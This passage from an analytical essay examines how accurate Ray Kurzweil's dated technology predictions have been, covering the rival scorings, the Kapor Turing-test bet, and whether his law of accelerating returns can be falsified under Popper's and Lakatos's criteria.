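More computing power would make progress too fast for people to keep up with only if thinking were what held progress back. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium. At a million times human speed, he says, they would make a century of progress in an hour. Progress at something like this speed might be possible in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check much of the work. But a trial that follows patients with a new brain implant for five years takes five years however fast its designers think. Better simulations might reduce the number of trials, but someone would still have to test the implant in people before anyone could safely merge with a machine.

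## How accurate have the dated predictions been?

Kurzweil says that 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 came true or nearly did. Volunteers who checked his predictions for that year put the figure at 42 per cent, and a later group put it at 24 per cent for his 2019 predictions. Much of the gap for 2009 comes from how generously each side read words such as "common" and "most".

### Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' scores

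In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a couple of years. He counted the first two groups as accurate, which gives his figure of 86 per cent. The programmer Dan Luu writes in *Futurist predictions* that people often repeat this figure.

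Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the book and claimed that 102 of them (94 per cent) were correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). His second count added 39 predictions but only 25 successes. A success rate therefore depends partly on how the scorer divides the text into separate predictions.

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, organised an independent check in which nine volunteers graded 172 statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false (*Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong 2013). He recruited them on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so those who stopped early still graded a fair sample. The nine gave 531 grades in total, with one person grading all 172 statements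 and another only ten. Other volunteers, on the site Youtopia, chose which statements to grade and graded more harshly.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and 34 assessors gave 3,078 grades to 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results.

| Who scored | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or nearly wrong |
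|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The 2019 assessors agreed moderately well. Armstrong measured the spread of their grades for each statement, which would be 0 if everyone gave the same grade and 2 if half chose "true" and half "false". The average spread was 0.97. The assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. These were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

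### Why the scores differ so much

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and the nine volunteers' score. Without the 12 predictions he graded "essentially correct", his score is still 78 per cent, and Armstrong had already given every prediction until 2011 to come true. Counting every undecided grade as correct would have raised the volunteers' figure only to 54 per cent.

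The wording of the predictions matters more. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and noted that new processors contained several "computers" each. Armstrong had told his volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt, and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected from a word like "routinely".

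Kurzweil also graded some plainly failed predictions as "partially correct." He had predicted that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. In 2010 he conceded that they didn't, but he gave the prediction partial credit because good dictation software had just reached phones. Grading like this helps explain why he counted only three predictions as wrong.

Armstrong's rules may have favoured Kurzweil because they had no penalty for triviality, so the volunteers could count a safe statement as a full success. For example, Kurzweil forecast intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which turned a failed forecast into a score of one out of two. But a reader of the results suggested that volunteers might not know about the newest products and might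 mark true statements false. That could explain some wrong marks on predictions about niche devices, but a prediction that something will be common is false if well-informed people haven't heard of it.

Self-assessment also tends to produce high marks. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines graded his own team's forecasts from the 1990s and found 66 per cent correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct. His total of 88 per cent is almost the same as Kurzweil's, although his team made different forecasts.

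### Five predictions and what happened

**A supercomputer with a brain's capacity.** In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that supercomputers would "achieve one human brain capacity by 2010", which he put at 20 quadrillion calculations a second. He pointed to IBM's Blue Gene, which was due to reach 1 quadrillion by 2005. It reached only about 280 trillion that year, less than a third of the plan. The fastest machine at the end of 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached 2.6 quadrillion, about an eighth of the predicted speed. IBM's Sequoia had a theoretical peak of 20 quadrillion in 2012, and Tianhe-2 exceeded that speed in a test in 2013.

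One critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil called it essentially correct. Both had a point, because the shortfall was eightfold, but supercomputers were roughly doubling in speed every year, so the hardware forecast was only about three years early.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019". He expected that by then parts of transistors would be just a few atoms wide, and that photolithography, the printing of circuits with light, would have reached its limit. But by 2019 manufacturers had just begun mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns than before. The thin silicon fins in Intel's newest transistors were about 7 nanometres wide, or some thirty atoms.

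Progress did slow. Nvidia fitted 21 billion transistors on its V100 chip in 2017 and 80 billion on the H100, a chip of the same size, in 2022. The count doubled every 2.6 years, compared with every two years in the version of Moore's law that Kurzweil used. Nvidia's 2024 B200 has two chips of about that size with 104 billion transistors each, which implies a doubling time of more than five years since the H100. Kurzweil was right that the old pace wouldn't last, but wrong that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019.

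**Computers that read.** Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "understanding and modeling what they have read" no later than the second decade of the century. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba slightly outscored people on a Stanford reading test in which every answer was a phrase from the passage. But the Stanford researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown in 2017 that adding one irrelevant sentence to a passage cut the average score of 16 such programs from 75 to 36 per cent.

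OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, after training it on hundreds of billions of words and word fragments from websites and books. It could summarise a new text or answer questions about it without special training for the task. If "by the second decade" means by the end of that decade, and if such a program really models what it reads, the prediction came true just in time. This is one of Kurzweil's most impressive forecasts, because little in the software of 2001 suggested it. A reader of Armstrong's results also noticed that Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology.

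**Life expectancy.** The 1999 book predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 years by 2019. In the United States it was 78.8 years in 2019, only about two years higher than in 1999. At that rate, it would take about two more centuries to reach 100. Even in Japan, life expectancy was only about 84 in 2019.

The forecast required a breakthrough against ageing itself. An American who reached 65 in 2019 could expect to live about 20 more years, so preventing every death before that age would have raised life expectancy to only about 85. Kurzweil was optimistic because he thought medicine was becoming an information technology and would therefore improve exponentially. The cost of reading a human genome did fall from nearly $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in 2019, but this didn't bring a comparable gain in life expectancy.

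Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 accelerating returns from computing would have "resulted in continued economic expansion". The Forbes writer Alex Knapp reviewed the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong, and The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, picked this one as its favourite from his review. The American economy was in recession from December 2007 to June 2009, and output in 2009 was about 2.5 per cent lower than the year before. Computing kept getting cheaper during the recession, as Kurzweil himself pointed out in 2010, but this didn't prevent the downturn in the rest of the economy.

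### Rennie's criticism and Kurzweil's answer

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, argued in IEEE Spectrum that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his other predictions had loopholes.

Rennie's main example of an unoriginal success was Kurzweil's best-known one, the forecast in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. But in 1981 France had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel network. By 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and about 750,000 Americans subscribed to similar services. Rennie accepts that the forecast came true, but thinks Kurzweil shouldn't get credit for the idea. This is fair, although many people who knew about Minitel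 in 1990 didn't expect such networks to spread across the world within ten years.

To illustrate the loopholes, Rennie quotes a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already true when he spoke, since people could buy a BlackBerry or a Treo smartphone in 2002. The 1999 book has a similar loophole. In it, an imaginary woman from the future tells Kurzweil that new drugs have ended most cancers as major killers, and he replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that. The passage would have made him look prophetic if such drugs had arrived, but his disclaimer kept it from counting as a failed prediction when they didn't.

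Kurzweil objected to the article, especially to the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted without Rennie's knowledge. In the 2010 essay, he argues more generally that critics pick out a few failures and ignore more than a hundred successes. That complaint is reasonable for short lists of failures, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's results, which cover the whole set of predictions.

He also says that critics at the time thought his forecasts were impossible or centuries away, not just a few years early. Replying to Knapp in 2012, he said even ideas such as self-driving cars "were considered crazy and centuries away", according to *Ray Kurzweil claims 2009 predictions mostly inarguably accurate*. For his boldest forecasts, the direction may well matter more than the exact year. But few people in 1999 thought thinner laptops or wireless printers were centuries away, and such predictions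 make up much of his score.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 has much clearer terms, because money depends on it. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who predicted that no machine would pass by then. According to the wager's listing, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

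Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each chat by text for two hours with each of four candidates, a computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's middle rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

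The second condition is demanding. Even if the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it only about 56 per cent of the time. A test session includes at least three such trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they choose together, or their stand-ins, would have to decide that.

The bet runs until the end of 2029. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning, according to a copy of *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) from that month. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats that year doesn't settle the bet, since a judge with two hours has far more time to find a weakness. Kurzweil himself rejected a claim by the organisers of a 2014 contest that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, and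 published a conversation to show the chatbot's failings, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

He was more flexible in his 2010 essay, where he argued that if a machine failed in 2029 but passed in 2033, his vision would still be "essentially correct" although Kapor would have won the money. But the bet was about the date, so a four-year delay would be a failed prediction, even if many people would agree with him about the vision.

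### Do hits on gadgets support a law of cosmic evolution?

A successful prediction favours one theory over another only if the other theory made that success less likely. Suppose Kurzweil's law, which covers everything since the first atoms, implied a 90 per cent chance that people would mostly use portable wireless computers by 2009. Someone who expected only that chips would keep getting smaller and cheaper could have given the same estimate. The success would then be no reason to prefer the broader law to the ordinary trend in chips.

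Many such successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because they aren't independent. If chips become small and cheap enough, light laptops, e-books, music players and phones with cameras all become practical at about the same time. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that a forecaster can turn one belief about Moore's law into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, which will mostly succeed or fail together.

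The predictions that best distinguish the two theories concern things a chip trend alone implies little about, such as human lifespans and the growth of the whole economy. Kurzweil did badly on both. His forecast about computers that read is better evidence for his view that cheap computation would lead to more intelligent software, but an engineer could hold that view without believing that cells, brains and computers all follow one law.

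## Can these theories be shown to be false?

Measurements can refute parts of these theories, and some parts have already failed. The general claim that history is accelerating towards a transhuman future is much harder to refute, because its defenders can choose the measure, the milestones and the deadline after seeing the results.

### Popper's demand for risky predictions

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck by the contrast between Albert Einstein's theory and those of the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that massive bodies bend light, which seemed unlikely by the physics of the day. If astronomers had looked for the bending in 1919 and not found it, that would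 have been strong evidence against the theory. Freud's and Adler's theories could explain anything a patient did, so no behaviour could count against them.

Popper wanted people to agree in advance which observations would refute a theory. He thought Marxism had begun as a science, because it made testable predictions, but had stopped being one when its followers added assumptions to explain away the failures. He thought untestable ideas could still be enlightening.

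Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test can largely be tested, because he and Mitchell Kapor agreed in advance on the rules and the 2029 deadline for their bet on it. The law of accelerating returns as a whole has no such agreed rules or deadline.

### Why a trend is not a law

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He named technical progress as one of the trends that people mistake for laws.

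A law states what always happens under certain conditions. For example, a thread that can carry only one pound will break under a two-pound weight. A trend only describes what has happened over some period, and it may stop when conditions change. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's example of a trend that Marx saw, the growing accumulation of means of production such as factories and machines. Popper replied that we should hardly expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

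Astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance because the solar system repeats its motions and almost nothing from outside disturbs it. Human societies keep changing in new ways, so Popper thought that being able to predict eclipses gave no reason to expect that we could predict revolutions.

He also argued that scientists have to test a law on new cases, but life on Earth has evolved only once. Someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, couldn't foresee that it would become a butterfly. If atoms, cells, brains and computers belong to one process, as Kurzweil says, that process is also a single case, and fitting a curve to it more closely doesn't provide a new case to test.

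This objection is weaker against claims about technology alone, because there are many technologies to compare. Béla Nagy and his colleagues tested rules about falling costs on 62 of them. Smart can also answer that his theory covers every planet with intelligent life, so other civilisations would provide the new cases Popper wanted, if astronomers ever found any.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends partly on discoveries that haven't been made yet. But forecasters can sometimes predict a quantity without knowing the inventions behind it. In 1975 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every two years, and it roughly did so for decades, although he couldn't have described the chips of 2005. Popper's argument is stronger against the forecast that people will merge with machines, because merging would require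 particular inventions that nobody yet knows how to make.

Popper's critics also doubt that he ruled out laws of history altogether. The philosopher Richard Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper hadn't shown laws of social development to be impossible or unknowable. Even so, anyone who claims to have found such a law has to say under what conditions it holds.

We can write such a conditional claim for computing. If research effort keeps growing by about 7 per cent a year, and chips keep getting harder to improve at the same rate as between 1971 and 2014, chip density will keep doubling every two years. We can use this version to work out when to expect a slowdown, which we can't do with Kurzweil's stronger claim that the singularity is inevitable. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone similarly objects to presenting Kurzweil's predictions as science, though not to the predictions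 themselves.

### Four ways to absorb contrary evidence

Kurzweil expects every paradigm to slow down before another replaces it, so a slowdown in one technology doesn't count against his theory. The successor to Moore's law that he expected by 2019 hasn't arrived, but a defender can say that computing is between paradigms. That may be true, but the theory sets no limit on how long the gap can last, so a defender can describe even a permanent slowdown as a pause. If the limit were ten years, we would know by 2029 whether the theory had failed.

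Defenders can also change the measure. When processor clock speeds stalled in the early 2000s, they could point to computing per dollar, which kept rising. Now that computing per dollar is behind schedule, they can point to the price of a given AI result, which is falling much faster. Each change is reasonable by itself, since users care more about results than about clock speeds. But with enough measures to choose from, one will usually look good. Suppose there are ten independent measures, and each has a 20 per cent chance of growing at the expected pace in a given decade even if there is no general law. The chance that at least one does so is

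1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Kurzweil used computing per dollar in 2001, 2005 and 2024, so this criticism applies less to him than to people who defend his hardware forecast by pointing to AI.

Milestones are even easier to adjust. To illustrate Kurzweil's argument, the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that it took five thousand years to get from the horse-drawn cart to the car, but less than a century to get from the car to the Moon landing. The second gap, from 1886 to 1969, is about a sixtieth of the first. If the next gap had shrunk as much, a comparable advance in transport would have come by the end of 1970, but there still hasn't been one. The chapter also mentions the two thousand years or more between homing pigeons and the telegraph, and the roughly 130 years between the telegraph and the internet. Someone who wants to see acceleration after 1970 can therefore switch from transport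 to communication.

Overcounting sources can make a choice of milestones look better supported than it is. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complains that Kurzweil claimed fifteen independent lists of milestones, although one was an average of thirteen of the others.

Loose definitions make it hard to check whether the predicted transition has happened. Kurzweil says that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. If he means computing power, enough data centres could fulfil the forecast without anyone merging with machines. If he means intelligence, no existing scale could show that one mind is a billion times as intelligent as another. Eden counts minds far beyond ours as part of every careful account of the singularity, and he argues that IQ tests would become meaningless for them. If he is right, the usual measure of intelligence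 could not be used to check Kurzweil's forecast.

### Forecasts that could fail

These theories are testable in at least some respects. Kurzweil published a formula that gives a definite amount of computing per dollar for every year, which was specific enough to check, and it failed. His main omission was not saying how large a miss would count as a failure.

Smart named observations that would count against his theory, such as radio signals that keep leaking from a civilisation with machine intelligence. Until astronomers find a civilisation to watch, the silence that Smart wants to explain fits both his theory and the view that we are alone.

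In 2006 Modis also tried to use his rival S-curves to turn Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" into a testable prediction. He asked how far growth continues after people first notice an explosion. He placed the knee of world population in 1950, at 28 per cent of an expected ceiling of 9 billion. He put the knee at 10 per cent of the ceiling for American oil production and about 3 per cent for Moore's law. He concluded that growth after a knee should always be less than a hundredfold.

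Modis then applied this hundredfold rule to supercomputers. Kurzweil's chart reaches 6 × 10²³ operations a second in 2045, so a further hundredfold gain would give at most 6 × 10²⁵. Modis put the ceiling lower, at 10²⁵, while Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ and beyond. But the hundredfold rule has a weak basis. Modis says that nobody can define the knee rigorously, and he notes that some historians would date the population explosion to the seventeenth century, which would lower his figure from 28 per cent to 8.

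Some of his more immediate forecasts have done badly:

- In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. It has reached about 92 per cent in the United States, according to Fisher and Severini, who add that he had called the figure notional.
- In 2006 he expected chips to improve at most about 30-fold before reaching their limit. Intel's desktop processors then had roughly 2 million transistors per square millimetre, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had about 98 million, nearly 50 times as many.
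- His ceiling of 9 billion for world population is well below the peak of about 10.3 billion that the United Nations now expects.

These misses don't refute S-curves in general, because Modis can fit a new one with a higher ceiling. Kurzweil can defend his theory in a similar way by appealing to the next paradigm. According to Modis, Kurzweil agrees that all his exponentials will eventually become S-curves, but puts this very far in the future. If neither man gives a date or a ceiling, almost any continued growth fits both views.

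### Does the theory predict new facts or only repair itself?

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher and colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought Popper's test was too strict. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory required. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit, and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Lakatos pointed out that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers could have blamed the atmosphere or some other obstacle and still kept Newton's theory.

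Astronomers kept Newton's theory when Mercury strayed from its predicted path and no one found a planet that could explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that Lakatos thought they were right to wait, even though Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's.

Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters refuse to give up the claims in its "hard core", but they can change the assumptions in the "protective belt" around it. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions only accommodate known facts. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, gives Marxism as an example of degeneration. Marxism had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society,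 and its supporters had to explain afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

The hard core of Kurzweil's programme is the claim that each stage of evolution speeds up the next. His list of paradigms, his doubling times and his estimates of the brain's capacity belong to the protective belt. Between 2001 and 2024, he replaced a shrinking doubling time for computing with a steady one of about sixteen months. The new version fits the record better, but only by giving up the riskier prediction, so the programme has been degenerating on hardware.

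Kurzweil's theory looks stronger on AI. He has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI for decades, even though many experts thought it far too early. If a machine passes the Kapor test by then, he will have made the kind of surprising prediction that Lakatos valued. But success with AI wouldn't show that the same law holds for nanotechnology and biotechnology.

The milestone lists in the cosmic part of the programme haven't led to a discovery like that of Neptune, which Galle found using predictions based on the path of Uranus. If the intervals between epochs followed a strict rule, palaeontologists might be able to use an unusually long one to work out when to look for a missing transition. So far, the lists mostly contain events that historians and geologists already knew about.

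Smart's theory predicts facts that few others would expect, which meets one of Lakatos's conditions, but it doesn't meet the other because astronomers haven't confirmed any of them. Lakatos advised patience with new programmes, which may need decades to produce results. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun implied that nearby stars should seem to shift during the year, and astronomers needed almost three centuries to detect the shift. Lakatos also saw nothing dishonest in working on a degenerating programme, provided its supporters keep a public record of its failures.

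### Do assumptions about history divide the two sides?

Fisher and Severini argue that technical facts can't settle whether advanced AI will transform society. They call people who expect this "transformationalists" and their opponents "sceptics". In their view, the two sides differ mainly on whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially.

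One account of growth describes three possible worlds. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If innovations multiply faster, they make further innovations easier and lead to a singularity. People's views of the future depend largely on which of these worlds they think we live in.

The sceptics make large assumptions too. Graeme Snooks, a systems theorist, accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism but offers his own model of cosmic and human history. Fisher and Severini think Modis assumes too much because he treats very different historical processes as cases of one natural growth curve.

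Surveying experts doesn't remove the problem. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential 2014 book on superintelligence, rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments and relied on surveys instead. But about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these respondents already shared the assumptions Bostrom was trying to avoid.

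They are right that these arguments depend heavily on assumptions about history, but they go too far when they say that none of these questions is open to scientific proof. Researchers can measure whether innovation is outpacing its bottlenecks in a given industry over a given period, as Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues did for chips. We can also test what a machine does without first deciding whether its intelligence is genuine. But we can't directly measure how much the distant past reveals about the next thirty years. Two people may agree on every fact about fossils and chips and still disagree about whether the Cambrian explosion is evidence about 2045.

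### Purpose, religion and the origin of a belief

Many critics see a religious idea in Kurzweil's theory. Eden cites the mocking phrase "rapture of the nerds", which compares the singularity to the moment when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. Kurzweil has encouraged the comparison. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, and he calls the spread of order the purpose of technological change and the singularity our destiny.

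He also has a personal reason to hope. His father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22, and he has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and other papers. He expects a future AI to use them, together with DNA and other people's memories, to recreate his father. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says this loss first drew him to the possibilities of future technology.

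None of this makes the theory false. Johannes Kepler looked for God's design in the planets and found laws that astronomers still use. Lakatos argues that a theory's scientific value depends on how well the facts support it, not on the mind that created it. Still, when someone strongly hopes for a result, there is good reason to want independent checks, particularly if the same person also chooses the milestones and grades the predictions.

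The charge of teleology, that the theory treats history as if it had a goal, concerns the theory's content rather than people's reasons for believing it. Chaisson describes much the same rise in complexity as Kurzweil and finds no purpose in it. We know of no observation that would differ depending on whether the universe had a purpose. Kurzweil could drop the idea of a purpose without changing any forecast of chip prices or AI, losing only the assurance that the outcome is inevitable.

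### Which claims can evidence refute?

The table restates the theory as six claims that evidence can refute, followed by three that it can't. Three of the six have already failed, but the data came before the table's tests for them, so defenders can dispute those tests, particularly the comparison of energy per operation in cells and brains.

People can still agree in advance on what would count as failure for the untested claims. A doubling time of sixteen months implies a gain of about 180-fold in ten years, so in the table a gain of less than half that counts as a failure. At the recent growth rate of 49 per cent a year, the gain would be only about 54-fold. The test of merger is easier to meet than Kurzweil's own forecast for the 2030s, because any kind of brain implant counts, not only nanobots.

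| Claim | Measure | Time window | Refuting result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar follows Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 8-bit calculations per second for $1,000 | 2001–2025 | Even the best-value chip is more than tenfold short | Failed: about 110-fold short in 2025 |
| Better tools outpace the growing difficulty of improving chips | Growth in chip density per unit of research effort | 1971–2014 | Growth per unit of effort falls | Failed: it fell about 18-fold |
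| Each epoch uses less energy per operation | Joules per operation in cells, brains and chips | All epochs so far | Energy rises from one epoch to the next | Failed: it rose at least a thousandfold from ribosome to synapse |
| Computing per dollar doubles every 16 months | 8-bit calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar | End of 2025 to end of 2035 | A gain of less than 90-fold | Untested |
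| Milestones converge on one date | End dates fitted by the same rules to several histories | Histories written between about 1700 and 2000 | Later histories give end dates more than a century later | Untested |
| People merge with machines | Memory and reasoning scores of healthy people with brain implants | Up to the end of 2039 | No implant raises the scores in a controlled trial | Untested |
| The universe has intelligence as its purpose | None | None | None | Cannot be tested |
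| A singularity will come eventually | No agreed measure | No deadline | None | Cannot be tested |
| Civilisations go on computing inside black holes | None available from outside | None | None | Cannot be tested from outside |
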